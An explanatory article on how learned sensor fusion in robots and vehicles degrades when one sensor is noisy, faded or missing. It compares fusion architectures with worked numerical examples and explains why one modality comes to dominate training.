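# How learned sensor fusion in robots fails when one sensor is noisy, faded or missing, and why dominant sensors matter

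## What does it mean for a robot to fuse its sensors, and for one of them to fail?

Sensor fusion combines measurements from several sensors into one estimate of the world, or into one decision about what to do next. Robots use it because no single sensor measures everything a task requires. A camera shows where an object is but seldom how firmly a gripper holds it. A touch sensor measures contact but gives no information about distant objects (Ušinskis, Nowicki and colleagues, *Sensor-Fusion Based Navigation for Autonomous Mobile Robot*, 2025). In many current robots, a neural network combines the measurements and learns from examples how much weight to give each sensor.

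In *Tactile Sensors Are an Effective Substitute for Wrist Cameras*, Yang, Tangri and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm to retrieve a marker from an opaque bag, using cameras outside the bag. Once the gripper went in, the fabric hid the fingers and the marker, so the only direct evidence of a grasp came from two pressure-sensitive pads on the fingers. The arm succeeded in 13 of 60 attempts with the cameras alone, and in 49 of 60 with the pads added and the same demonstrations to learn from. The experiment used one robot and one training run per condition, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain, but a gap of 60 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance.

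A *modality* is one kind of sensor input, such as camera images, touch, force or LiDAR points (distances measured with laser pulses), and its data over time form a *stream*. An *encoder* is the part of the network that turns a raw reading into *features*, which are numbers meant to keep the information the task needs. *Fusion* is the step that combines the modalities. A *prediction* is whatever the network outputs, such as a box around a pedestrian. A *policy* is a trained model that turns a robot's observations into actions.

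In the bag experiment each pad produced a map of 32 by 16 pressure values. Yang and colleagues enlarged the maps to the size of a camera image so that one encoder could process both. The encoder reduced each map and image to a 7 by 7 grid with 512 numbers in each cell. A transformer, a network in which every part of the input can influence every other, then processed the grids together and output the next 19 sets of joint positions. The pads delivered about 99 readings a second and the cameras about 30, so the researchers paired each step with the touch reading nearest to it in time. *Making Sense of Vision and Touch* (2019), an earlier study of peg insertion, also lists differences in dimension, sampling rate and range of values as obstacles to combining the two senses.

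Designers can fuse sensor data at different stages of processing. *Multimodal Fusion and Vision-Language Models* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes early fusion of raw data, mid fusion of features and late fusion of separate decisions. The choice of stage affects how far a fault in one sensor's data can spread.

### Accuracy and insurance

Engineers usually expect an extra sensor to improve results when everything works and to protect the system when something breaks. *A Systematic Review of Perception System and Simulators for Autonomous Vehicles Research* credits the fusion of redundant data with both higher accuracy and better fault tolerance. But a system can gain accuracy from fusion when all its sensors work and still fail when one of them breaks.

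The effect of a sensor failing depends largely on how the sensors relate. Following the roboticist Hugh Durrant-Whyte, *A Review of Data Fusion Techniques* calls sources *redundant* when they provide information about the same target, and *complementary* when they represent different parts of the scene. A pair of sensors can be both. A car's camera and LiDAR both detect the vehicle ahead, but only the camera detects the colour of a traffic light. The relation can also change during a task. In an example from *Multi-Modal Manipulation via Multi-Modal Policy Consensus* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025), vision guides an arm for the first 90% of its path towards an object in an opaque container, then becomes useless just as touch becomes critical.

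For redundant sensors a little arithmetic separates the two promises. Suppose two range sensors measure the distance to a wall, with independent random errors whose standard deviations are s₁ and s₂. The textbook rule for combining two such Gaussian estimates, which Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) derive in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, weights each reading by the inverse of its variance:

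fused distance = (m₁/s₁² + m₂/s₂²) / (1/s₁² + 1/s₂²)

fused variance = 1 / (1/s₁² + 1/s₂²)

If the wall is 100 cm away and each sensor has a typical error of 1 cm, the rule takes a plain average and the typical error falls to about 0.7 cm. If the second sensor then sticks at 60 cm, the average becomes 80 cm, which is 20 cm wrong. The formula still gives an uncertainty of about 0.7 cm because the stated variances have not changed. The first sensor alone would have been right to within about a centimetre.

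Extra sensors therefore protect a robot from a bad reading only if some mechanism detects that reading and reduces its weight. *A Survey on Data Quality for Dependable Monitoring in Wireless Sensor Networks* describes how, with enough redundancy, comparison and voting among sensors that monitor the same area can expose a faulty one and recover a corrected value from the rest. This takes at least three sensors, because when only two disagree, there is no way to tell from their readings which is wrong. Complementary sensors can't be checked against each other on anything that only one of them measures. For example, a camera outside the bag can't reveal a false touch reading inside it. Adding a complementary sensor may therefore raise accuracy a great deal, but also add one more component whose failure ruins the task.

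Adding a sensor does not always make a learned model more accurate, even when none of the sensors is broken. *ManiFeel* (2025), a simulated benchmark for vision and touch, includes an exploration task inside a closed container. A policy with vision alone succeeded in 42.9% of trials, one with touch alone in 63.5%, and one with both in 55.6%. *ManiFeel* attributes this to the heavily obscured images, which added uninformative signals and made learning worse. Yang and colleagues may have seen a similar effect when they added a wrist camera to their touch-equipped arm. Successes in the bag task fell from 49 to 43 out of 60, though the difference was not statistically significant.

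### Three faults

Let x be a clean reading from one modality, such as an image, a touch map or a set of distances. Three simple operations on x cover much of what researchers mean by a degraded sensor.

- *Noisy*: the model receives x + e, where e is a random error, often drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero.
- *Faded*: the model receives a·x, where a lies between 0 and 1, so that the signal keeps its pattern and loses strength.
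- *Off*: the content of x disappears, and something else fills its place. The substitute may be zeros, another constant, the last good reading, or a *mask token*, a fixed set of numbers that stands for "no data".

Each kind of sensor failure has ordinary physical causes. Gammelli and colleagues discuss the electronic noise, timing errors and surface effects that degrade readings from cameras and ranging sensors. Engineers also commonly see wear, dirt and broken wires.

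| Sensor | Noisy | Faded | Off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Electronic noise in the image chip | Dusk, or fog that lowers contrast | An object covers the lens |
| LiDAR | Timing errors in the returning pulse | Dark surfaces that return little light | The unit loses power |
| Touch | Electrical noise in the pad | A worn pad that responds weakly | A broken wire in the finger |
| Sonar | Noise in the timing circuit | Soft material that absorbs the sound | A smooth, slanted surface that deflects the echo |

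The formulas are simplifications, and the one for fading is the crudest. Multiplying every pixel by 0.3 imitates a dark image fairly well, but multiplying LiDAR coordinates by 0.3 would move every object to less than a third of its true distance, whereas real fading in LiDAR mostly makes points go missing. Compensating for fading in the electronics or software also amplifies the noise, so a faded signal becomes a noisy one. If a weakened signal arrives as a·x + e and the software divides by a to restore its strength, the result is x + e/a, which means the noise grows tenfold when a is 0.1.

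Treating sensor error as random also leaves out many real faults. Gammelli and colleagues define error as the measured value minus the true one, and separate random errors from *systematic* ones, which repeat in a predictable way. For example, a sonar pulse that bounces off several surfaces travels too far, so the sonar repeatedly overestimates the distance. The touch pads in the bag experiment had a similar weakness, because their baseline readings varied after replacement.

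Systematic errors can do more damage than random ones of the same size. *Assembling Two Parts in One Hand* (2026) tested a policy that assembles a marker within a robot hand. The policy's reward was 963.7 under Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 3 cm, but 670.9 under a constant 3 cm offset added to a baseline level of noise. This is probably because random errors change direction from step to step and partly cancel, while a constant offset does not.

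### Announced and silent faults

The choice of substitute for a missing sensor stream matters because some substitutes look like real data. An array of zeros is a black picture to an image encoder. An open hand also produces zeros in a touch map. A repeated last frame is a valid image of a motionless scene.

A fault is *announced* when the model receives a signal that the stream is missing, such as a mask token or a separate flag, and has seen that signal in training. A fault is *silent* when false data keep arriving in the normal format with nothing to mark them as false. Zeros can be either. If the training examples included zeros that meant "no sensor", the network may have learned how to respond to them; otherwise they are just wrong readings. In the example of the two range sensors, if the failure is announced, the system drops the stuck sensor and its typical error rises from 0.7 cm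 back to 1 cm, whereas a silent failure causes an error of 20 cm.

Leaving a sensor out before training differs from both. Yang and colleagues left out the wrist images during training as well as in use, so their network never came to depend on them. Their comparison measures how much a wrist camera or touch pad helps a policy trained with it, relative to one trained without it. It does not measure what happens when a policy trained with a wrist camera loses it halfway into the bag.

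An undetected fault in one sensor can make a fused system perform worse than a single working sensor would. *Perception Beyond the Visible* (Mohan, 2026) describes this as a recurring failure in models that combine LiDAR with cameras to label a three-dimensional scene. Sensor failures and calibration drift can cut the panoptic quality of leading models (a standard score for labelling a scene and separating its objects) by 5 to 16 percentage points. Mohan also warns that perception models often make overconfident errors under these conditions, so a planner that relies on their output may have no cue to slow down.

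### Recorded data and closed loops

How much a fault matters also depends on whether the model's output changes what the sensors measure next. If a pedestrian detector tested on a recording misses someone in frame 40, frame 41 is unchanged. A robot at work runs in a *closed loop*, so if a policy closes the gripper beside the marker, the next readings come from an empty grip and perhaps from a marker pushed deeper into the bag. A small error can lead the robot into situations that its training data barely cover, but a later reading may also reveal the miss in time for a second try. *Tactile-based Multimodal Fusion in Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey, adds that, unlike recognition tasks, control has to obey the physics of contact and run in real time.

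Good scores on recordings are therefore weak evidence of how a policy will behave on a robot. On a plug-insertion task, Yang and colleagues tested three saved versions of each policy on the real robot, with ten attempts per version. The version with the lowest prediction error on held-out recordings did not succeed most often. Ten attempts is a small sample, but the result led the team to choose the plug-insertion policies by physical trials.

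### What classical filters make explicit

Sensor fusion is much older than neural networks, and the older methods handle doubt about a sensor in the open. The Kalman filter, the standard example, keeps a running estimate of a quantity such as the robot's position. At each step it predicts the next value from a model of the motion and then corrects the prediction with a measurement. For a single directly measured quantity the correction is

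new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction), with K = P / (P + R)

Here P is the variance of the prediction and R is the variance of the sensor's noise, which the engineer supplies. If P and R are both 1, K is 0.5 and the filter moves halfway towards the measurement. If the engineer raises R to 9 because the sensor has become noisy, K falls to 0.1 and the filter moves only a tenth of the way.

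The filter is still vulnerable to silent faults, because a broken sensor keeps the weight of a healthy one until somebody changes R. But R states explicitly how noisy the sensor is assumed to be, and P and R together give the expected gap between the measurement and the prediction. If both are 1 square centimetre, that gap should be about 1.4 cm, so a gap of 40 cm is an obvious sign that something is wrong, and an engineer can add a rule that rejects such readings.

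But a Kalman filter needs equations that link the robot's state to each measurement. Engineers can write them for a range sensor, but nobody has a usable one for the image of a crumpled bag, so learned fusion took over such tasks. A learned policy has no noise covariance R to inspect or edit. Its weighting of the sensors is implicit in its parameters, about 57 million of them in the bag experiment, and reflects what worked on the training data. If every stream was clean during training, the network had no examples of when to discount one, and training may have given one modality more influence than its information justifies.

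Published results differ on how well robots cope when a sensor fails. *Factorizing Diffusion Policies for Observation Modality Prioritization* (2025) reports that existing policies of one widely used type fail catastrophically when something blocks a camera. Chen and colleagues report that their design kept working with an opaque card over one of its cameras. When data from one sensor becomes noisy, faded or missing, does a trained model still use the good information from the others, and what in its design, training and task determines whether it does?

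## How does each kind of fusion work, and how does a fault pass through it?

When one sensor is faulty, whether a trained model still uses the good information from the others depends partly on where the network joins them. Late fusion, mid fusion, mixtures of experts and low-rank fusion join modalities at different points. A small made-up example shows how a fault passes through each.

Suppose a robot has to choose how hard to grip an object. One encoder reduces the camera image to a single number, v, and another reduces the touch map to a single number, t. Both numbers are 1, and the correct force is 2 newtons. The weights in these formulas were chosen to make every design give 2 when both sensors work, not learned through training.

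| Design | Formula | Clean | Camera faded (v = 0.5) | Camera off (v = 0) | Camera falsely high (v = 3) | Touch off (t = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late | 0.8(2v) + 0.2(2t) | 2 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 5.2 | 1.6 |
| Mid | 2·max(0, v + t − 1) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Experts | outputs 2v and 2t, weighted by softmax(2v, t) | 2 | 1.5 | 1.46 | 5.97 | 1.76 |
| Low-rank | 2(0.9v + 0.1)(0.9t + 0.1) | 2 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 5.6 | 0.2 |

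The falsely high reading represents a single large error, such as one that glare might cause. Setting v to 0 for a dead camera is a simplification, because the layers of a real encoder add constants and usually turn a black image into nonzero features.

### Late fusion

In late fusion each modality has a complete predictor of its own, and only the predictions meet. Gong, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Negative Learning*, write the combination as a weighted sum:

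f(x) = w₁f₁(x₁) + w₂f₂(x₂) + …, where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1

Here x₁ is the input from one modality and f₁ is the prediction from that input alone. In the grip example, the camera's predictor gives 2v, the touch predictor gives 2t, and the weights are 0.8 and 0.2.

A camera fault affects the fused answer only through the camera's term. If the fault shifts the camera's prediction, the fused answer shifts by 0.8 times as much, while the touch term stays at 0.4. With the camera off, the touch predictor still gives the right answer, 2, but its weight is only 0.2. The camera's predictor outputs zero, which is still weighted as a real prediction, so the fused answer is 0.4.

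The repair is easy if the system knows that the camera has failed. It drops the camera's term and rescales the remaining weight from 0.2 to 1, which brings the answer back to 2. This works for the falsely high reading too.

Rescaling also requires the touch predictor to be right by itself. Training each predictor separately encourages this, but training only the weighted sum does not. For example, if the camera predictor gives 2.25v and the touch predictor gives 1t, the weighted sum on clean input is also 2, since 0.8 × 2.25 + 0.2 × 1 = 2. If the system then drops the camera and rescales the touch weight to 1, the answer is 1 instead of 2.

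For small errors, Gong and colleagues prove a guarantee about classifiers that use late fusion. Let ξ₁ be the margin by which the first modality's score for the right class exceeds its score for the closest competing class, and let τ₁ be a limit on how fast that margin can change as the input changes. With two modalities, the smallest disturbance that can change the decision is at least

(w₁ξ₁ + w₂ξ₂) / √((w₁τ₁)² + (w₂τ₂)²)

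Suppose both limits τ are 1. If both margins are 2, equal weights guarantee safety against disturbances up to about 2.8, while weights of 0.8 and 0.2 guarantee it only up to about 2.4. If the second modality is uninformative and has a margin of 0, the unequal weights do better, with a guarantee up to about 1.9 compared with 1.4 for equal weights. The best weights therefore depend on how informative each sensor is at the moment, and fixed weights can't adapt to that. The guarantee also usually doesn't cover losing a sensor completely, because that is usually a much larger disturbance.

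Some systems multiply predictions instead of adding them. *Training-Free Robust Multimodal Learning via Sample-Wise Jacobian Regularization* (Gao, Ren and colleagues, 2022) starts from a rule that multiplies two networks' class probabilities, divides each product by the class's frequency and rescales the results to add up to 1. The rule assumes that the modalities are independent once the class is fixed.

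Suppose two classes are equally common and the touch network gives the right one a probability of 0.9. If the network behind a dead camera gives each class 0.5, the normalized product stays at 0.9, while a plain average falls to 0.7. If the camera's network instead gives the right class only 0.01, the product falls to about 0.08 and the average to about 0.46. Multiplication is therefore unaffected by a broken sensor whose network is undecided, but does badly when that network is confidently wrong. The second case is hard to dismiss because Mohan warns that perception models can be overconfident.

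Even when every sensor works, a model that keeps its predictors separate and only combines their finished predictions cannot learn patterns that span several sensors' signals. *A Comparison of Fusion Techniques for Multi-Modal Human Activity Recognition* (Mohamady, Burchard and Van Laerhoven, 2026) gives an example from wearable sensors, where humid air together with repetitive arm motion may identify an activity better than either signal does alone.

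### Two meanings of "late fusion"

Published work uses "late fusion" for two different operations. Gong and colleagues use it for combining predictions. *MULTIBENCH* (Liang, Lyu and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark that comes with code for 20 multimodal methods, uses it for placing the features from separate encoders end to end (concatenation) and passing them to a shared classifier. This second operation is mid fusion in Han and colleagues' division. *Tensor Fusion Network for Multimodal Sentiment Analysis* (Zadeh, Chen and colleagues, 2017) calls concatenation *early* fusion.

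Mohamady and colleagues call feature concatenation "late embedding fusion" to distinguish it from "decision-level" fusion, but they list it simply as "Late Fusion" in their results. On clean data, concatenation came second among their seven methods and decision-level fusion tied for last, so whether "late fusion works well" is true can depend on which of the two it refers to.

The kind of step that follows the join matters more for faults than the name of the fusion type. If a single linear layer follows the concatenation, it computes a weighted sum of v and t, and a camera fault stays in the camera's term, as it does in late fusion. Gao and colleagues prove that their multiplication rule is equivalent to adding the two networks' raw class scores and correcting for how common each class is. A fixed linear layer on the concatenated scores can do the same. A fault in one modality begins to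 interfere with the others when a *nonlinear* step follows the join, as it usually does in mid fusion.

### Mid fusion

The simplest mid fusion is feature concatenation followed by a small network. If v and t are now whole feature vectors, the steps are

h = φ(Wᵥv + Wₜt + b), then y = Uh + c

Training sets the matrices Wᵥ, Wₜ and U and the constants b and c. The first formula contains a sum because multiplying the concatenated vector by one large matrix is the same as multiplying each part by its own matrix and adding the results. The function φ is nonlinear. A common choice is max(0, ·), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Each number in h can then depend on both modalities at once.

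The grip example has one such number, max(0, v + t − 1), which the output layer doubles. It is positive only when the two features add up to more than 1. This can be a sensible rule to learn because it stops the robot from gripping on weak evidence. But with the camera off, v + t − 1 is 0, so the output is 0 even though the touch feature is correct.

Here, the robot loses the use of touch as well as vision when the camera is off. Raising t from 0 to 1 raises the answer from 0 to 2 when the camera input is clean, but leaves it at 0 when the camera is off. A falsely high camera reading keeps the hidden number positive, so changes in touch still count in full, but it adds 4 to the answer.

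Knowing about the fault helps less than it does in late fusion. Once the nonlinear step has mixed the two features, there is no camera term to drop and no weight to rescale. Setting v to 0 caused the failure in the first place. Setting it to 1, the clean value, would restore the right answer, but in a real task the clean value keeps changing and the robot can no longer measure it.

*Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) describes the same problem in cars. The detectors it studies convert camera images and LiDAR points into two bird's-eye-view (BEV) feature maps of the road. The network stacks the two maps and passes them through convolutions, layers that combine neighbouring cells. If the LiDAR part becomes corrupt or fills with zeros, the stacked map no longer resembles anything the later layers were trained on, and the bad features spread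 through those layers. The standard detectors in the paper's tests scored zero without LiDAR, even though all the cameras still worked.

Zhang and colleagues attribute part of this collapse to over-reliance on LiDAR, so concatenation may not be the only cause. A concatenation network with suitable weights could in principle ignore an array of zeros. Concatenation lets a LiDAR fault disturb how the network uses camera features, and the weights determine how much.

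### Mixtures of experts

*Domain-Specialized Object Detection via Model-Level Mixtures of Experts* (2026) traces the mixture of experts to a framework by Jacobs and colleagues, which dates from 1991. It also describes sensor fusion as a common use, with experts that work on different modalities and a learned rule for combining them. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, give the general formula:

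y = G₁(x)E₁(x) + G₂(x)E₂(x) + …

Each E is an expert. The gate G computes the experts' weights from the current input, whereas late fusion with fixed weights uses the same ones for every input. *Choosing Smartly* (2017) gives each modality its own expert network to detect objects in changing environments. The gate uses features from a high layer of every expert to weight the experts' outputs. Chen and colleagues combine whole robot policies in a similar way.

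*Soft* gating gives every expert some weight. The gate computes a score for each expert, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. For two experts with scores a and b, the first expert's weight is eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ). In the grip example, the scores are 2v and t, which are 2 and 1 on clean input, so the camera's expert gets a weight of 0.73 and the touch expert gets 0.27. Both experts output 2, so the mixture also outputs 2.

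A camera fault changes the output of this model's camera expert. It also changes the gate's scores, and therefore the weights. Freezing the weights at their values for clean input would separate the two effects, because only the expert's output would then change.

| Camera fault | Answer with weights frozen at 0.73 and 0.27 | New weight of the camera's expert | Actual answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off (v = 0) | 0.54 | 0.27 | 1.46 |
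| Falsely high (v = 3) | 4.92 | 0.99 | 5.97 |

This gate raises the camera's weight whenever the camera's feature is large, although the strength of a signal is a poor guide to its accuracy. When the camera is off, the gate shifts weight to touch and corrects most of the resulting error. But it gives the camera nearly all the weight when the camera reads falsely high, which makes the answer worse.

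The double entry also turns unbiased noise into a biased answer. Suppose v varies between 0.5 and 1.5, with an average of 1. The late, mid and low-rank formulas give errors of equal size in both directions, which cancel over time. The mixture gives 1.5 for the low reading and 2.88 for the high one, an average of 2.19, because it gives high readings more weight than low ones.

In the driving system that Zhang and colleagues built to prevent LiDAR failures from spreading, a LiDAR fault can enter in three places. Both of its experts turn camera images into a map of the road seen from above, but expert A uses LiDAR to help place the image features and expert B does not. A gate takes the average and maximum of the LiDAR features, passes them through two small layers and produces a number α between 0 and 1. The combined camera map is

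αA + (1 − α)B

Another block then joins this map to the raw LiDAR features and applies a second gate to every element of the result. A LiDAR fault therefore reaches expert A, the number α and the final block. Zhang and colleagues state that α is not a calibrated estimate of how reliable the LiDAR is. Training adjusts α to improve detection and includes examples without LiDAR or without cameras, which can favor relying on expert B when LiDAR is missing.

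A gate can also act on features instead of predictions. Liang and colleagues describe gated units that compute z₁ ∘ h(z₂), where z₁ and z₂ are the features of two modalities, h produces numbers between 0 and 1, and ∘ is element-wise multiplication. If the second modality fails and h falls towards 0, the unit suppresses the healthy features of the first.

#### Sparse gating

*Sparse* gating keeps only the k experts with the highest scores and gives the rest a weight of exactly zero. Shazeer and colleagues introduced their version to save computation, because the network can skip the experts it does not use. An expert with zero weight also contributes no error. Suppose the grip model keeps only its top expert. When the camera is dead, it scores 0 and touch scores 1, so the model uses only the touch expert and the answer is exactly 2. With the falsely high reading, the model uses only the camera's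 expert and the answer is 6.

The switch between experts is abrupt. As the camera fades, its score stays above the touch score until v falls to 0.5, where the answer jumps from about 1 to 2. On a robot, the grip force could jump back and forth if v hovers around that threshold. Shazeer and colleagues mention these "theoretically scary discontinuities" and report no practical trouble from them, but they were training language models, whose output doesn't drive a motor.

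Their gate tended to select the same few experts, because the experts it selected more often trained faster, and it then selected them even more. A penalty for uneven use counteracted this. If a robot's gate came to select mostly the camera's expert in the same way, the touch expert would get little training and be a poor fallback.

Sun, Nittala and Burkholz (2026), in *Robustness of Mixtures of Experts to Feature Noise*, treat the two entry points of a fault separately in their mathematics. They study a linear model whose input is divided into blocks. In each sample, only one block carries a signal, but all of them carry noise. A sparse model sends the sample to the expert for the block with the signal, while a *dense* model, which uses all its weights on every input, also picks up noise from the other blocks.

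For example, suppose there are two equally likely blocks with one number each, the signal has a variance of 9, the noise has a variance of 1 in training and 4 in testing, and the true output equals the signal. The formulas of Sun and colleagues then give a mean squared error of about 3.3 for the sparse model and 5.7 for the dense one.

That advantage depends on the gate still picking the right expert. Sun and colleagues also consider a disturbance that looks like a strong signal in the wrong block, so the gate sends the sample to the wrong expert. A dense model may then do better, because it still gives the right block some weight. The grip example shows the same difference between a dead camera and one that reads falsely high. The theory applies only loosely to robots, because a robot's camera and touch pads often carry useful signals at the same time.

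Some experts specialise in a kind of interaction between modalities rather than in a single sensor. *Tackling Multimodal Learning Challenges with Mixture-of-Expert*, a 2026 survey by Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, includes models with experts for cases such as when the modalities agree or when only their combination is informative. In such a model, a camera fault enters every expert that takes camera features as input, so turning off one expert does not remove it.

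### Tensor Fusion and its low-rank form

Late fusion cannot represent interactions between features, and with concatenation the network has to learn them. Zadeh and colleagues built Tensor Fusion to compute them explicitly when judging the opinion in a video review from the speaker's words, face and voice. For example, "This movie is sick" is ambiguous in print, but it is praise if the speaker smiles and criticism if the speaker frowns.

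Tensor Fusion appends the constant 1 to each feature vector and takes the *outer product*, which multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the others. For two modalities,

Z = [v, 1] ⊗ [t, 1]

In the grip example this produces four numbers: vt, v, t and 1. The product vt measures the interaction, and the appended 1s preserve v and t as separate entries. *The Verbal and Non Verbal Signals of Depression* (2019), which applies the method to pairs of modalities, gives that as the reason for the constant. With three modalities, Zadeh and colleagues get seven groups of terms: one for each modality alone, one for each pair and one for all three together. Later layers then learn how much weight to give each term. In the form that Liu, Shen and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Low-rank Multimodal Fusion with Modality-Specific Factors*, use, the next step is a linear layer:

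h = W·Z + b

Without the constant, the only entry in the grip example would be vt. A model that computes 2vt is right on clean input, but when v = 0 it gives 0 for every value of t, whatever the weight on vt. With three modalities and no constants, every entry is a product of all three, so losing any one sets the whole table to zero. The appended 1s add entries that leave out the lost modality, and these still carry the values of the surviving ones.

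Using the full table takes many weights. In the video task, the vectors had 128, 32 and 32 numbers, and appending the constant added one to each, so the table had 129 × 33 × 33 = 140,481 entries. *Tensor Networks Meet Neural Networks* (2023) counts 17,981,568 weights in a layer that maps this table to 128 outputs.

Liu and colleagues avoid the table by restricting W to a sum of r simple products, where r is the *rank*. For two modalities the layer becomes

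h = (A₁[v, 1]) ∘ (B₁[t, 1]) + … + (Aᵣ[v, 1]) ∘ (Bᵣ[t, 1])

The network learns the A and B matrices during training. It projects each modality separately, multiplies the projections element by element and adds up the r results, without ever building Z. (Liu and colleagues also print a version that adds before it multiplies, which gives the same result only when r is 1. In practice, they use the order shown here.) At rank 4, the video layer would need 4 × (129 + 33 + 33) × 128 = 99,840 weights, about 180 times fewer.

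The grip formula is a case of rank 1. Multiplied out, it is

2(0.9v + 0.1)(0.9t + 0.1) = 1.62vt + 0.18v + 0.18t + 0.02

With the camera off, the first two terms disappear and the answer is 0.18 + 0.02 = 0.2. Touch still contributes because of the constant, but its weight is small. A camera fault also changes how strongly the model responds to touch. On clean input, a small change in t changes the answer by 1.8 times as much. That factor falls to 0.18 with the camera off and rises to 5.04 with the falsely high reading, so an error in one sensor can amplify noise in the other. In the late-fusion formula, the factor for touch is 0.4 in all three cases.

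Low rank also limits which weights are possible. With rank 1, the weights on vt, v, t and 1 come from multiplying two brackets, so the weight on vt times the constant term must equal the weight on v times the weight on t (here 1.62 × 0.02 = 0.18 × 0.18). The plain sum v + t breaks this rule because the first product is 0 and the second is 1. Rank 2 allows it, as v·1 + 1·t. A model with too low a rank may therefore be unable to combine a strong interaction with strong separate use of each sensor.

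Multiplication can also make training harder. Mohamady and colleagues used a learning rate five times higher for low-rank fusion than for their other methods to compensate for vanishing gradients, which are training signals that become too small to change the weights. When a network multiplies three small numbers, the product is even smaller, and so is the signal that flows back through it.

### Same design, different weights

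In the grip example, the mixture of experts comes closest to the right answer when the camera is off, and mid fusion does worst. This order results from the chosen weights. The versions below use the same four designs and also give 2 on clean input.

| Design with other weights | Camera off | Camera falsely high | Touch off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late: 0.2(2v) + 0.8(2t) | 1.6 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| Mid: 2·max(0, 0.2v + 0.8t) | 1.6 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
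| Experts: outputs 2v and 2t, weighted by softmax(−v, t) | 1.46 | 2.07 | 0.54 |
| Low-rank: 2(0.1v + 0.9)(0.9t + 0.1) | 1.8 | 2.4 | 0.2 |

With the camera off, the mixture of experts now does worst and low-rank fusion does best, so the toy example can't be used to rank the designs. Late and mid fusion give identical answers because the new mid-fusion weights keep the hidden number at or above zero, where the nonlinear step has no effect.

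Depending on the model's design, a fault can pass through one term of a sum, into a shared hidden layer, through an expert and a gate, or into a product. The learned weights determine how large the resulting error is. In the second table, every model tolerates a faulty camera fairly well but fails when the touch sensor is faulty instead. Tests on clean data could not have shown any of this, because all eight models give exactly the same answer when both sensors work.

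## Why does one sensor come to dominate a trained model?

In a real robot, training sets the weights that determine how a fault affects the output, and it often gives one modality most of the influence. The *dominant modality* is the one whose loss or corruption changes the model's output most. Dominance can be sensible, but it becomes *over-reliance* when the model depends on a modality more than that modality's information about the task justifies, leaving usable information in the others unused.

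### When the better sensor should lead

Suppose two sensors measure the same quantity with independent errors, whose standard deviations are 0.5 and 1. A fused estimate gives the better sensor a weight of w and the other a weight of 1 − w. The variance of its error is

fused variance = 0.5²w² + 1²(1 − w)²

The slope of this expression is 0.5w − 2(1 − w), which is zero when w = 0.8. The best weights are therefore 0.8 and 0.2, which match the inverse-variance rule for the two range sensors (the inverse variances here are 4 and 1). These weights give a typical error of 0.45. The better sensor alone gives 0.5 and a plain average gives 0.56, so weighting the two sensors equally is worse than ignoring the weaker one.

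Losing the better sensor hurts even an ideal system. If the system detects the failure and switches to the other sensor, its typical error still rises from 0.45 to 1, and no fusion method can avoid that. A large drop in performance therefore doesn't prove over-reliance. It is fairer to compare the fused model with a *unimodal baseline*, a model trained on one modality alone. If a fused model that has lost its camera does much worse than a model trained on touch alone, it is failing to use available touch information. Even then, training may have produced the right weights for clean data, and the model may have had no way to change them after the fault.

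### Equal information, unequal weight

Now take two sensors that carry exactly the same information. One gives v = 3x, the other gives t = x, and the model has to output x. It is linear:

prediction = a·v + b·t = (3a + b)x

Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly changes each weight in the direction that reduces the error. If the average of x² is 1 and the loss is half the mean squared error, each step changes a in proportion to 3(1 − 3a − b) and b in proportion to (1 − 3a − b). The weight on v always moves three times as far, because v is three times as large. With both weights starting at zero and a learning rate of 0.05, training goes like this:

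| Step | a | b | Share of x still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.225 | 0.075 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.2625 | 0.0875 | 0.125 |
| Limit | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |

The final prediction is 0.9x from v plus 0.1x from t. Sensor v supplies 90% only because its scale is larger, and switching v off leaves a prediction of only 0.1x. Sensor t is perfect, and a model trained on t alone would have learned the weight b = 1. In joint training, b stopped at 0.1 because both weights are trained on the same error, and once v's contribution had removed most of that error, almost no gradient was left for t.

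Every pair of weights with 3a + b = 1 fits the clean data perfectly, including a = 1/6 and b = 1/2, which makes the two contributions equal. Dividing v by 3 before training would also lead to equal contributions, and engineers routinely rescale inputs for reasons like this. But in a deep network, the encoders set the scale of their own features during training, so rescaling the raw inputs doesn't guarantee equal contributions. Even with equal contributions, losing one sensor would reduce the output to half of x.

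### One sensor carries more of the information

The simplest cause of dominance is that one sensor supplies most of what the task requires. Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions*, measure this by splitting the information that two modalities carry about a target into four parts:

- *redundancy* (R), which either modality can supply alone
- *unique information* (U₁ and U₂), which only modality 1 or only modality 2 can supply
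- *synergy* (S), which appears only when the two are combined

The parts add up to the total information in bits. For example, if the target is 1 exactly when two random binary inputs differ, neither input alone gives any information about it, but together they determine it. The total is one bit, and all of it is synergy.

To define the parts, Liang and colleagues consider every joint distribution q that preserves each modality's own relation to the target Y but may change how the two modalities occur together. Unique information is the least that a modality can add to the other under any such q:

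U₁ = min I_q(X₁; Y | X₂)

Liang and colleagues applied this to MuJoCo Push, a simulated task in which a robot arm pushes a round puck across a table, touching it only some of the time. The model has to estimate the puck's position from small greyscale images and from time-series data such as contact forces and the position of the arm's tip. The dataset has 1,000 recorded runs of 250 steps each. They sorted the puck's positions into ten bins and estimated the four parts with both BATCH, which uses neural networks, and CVX, which first groups the data into clusters.

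| Estimator | Redundancy | Unique to the image | Unique to the time series | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BATCH | 0.75 | 1.79 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| CVX | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

The BATCH estimate of the total information is 2.65 bits. The image alone can supply 2.54 bits (its unique information plus the redundancy), so the time series adds only 0.11 bits. This explains why the fused model in Liang and colleagues' experiments did no better than the image-only model.

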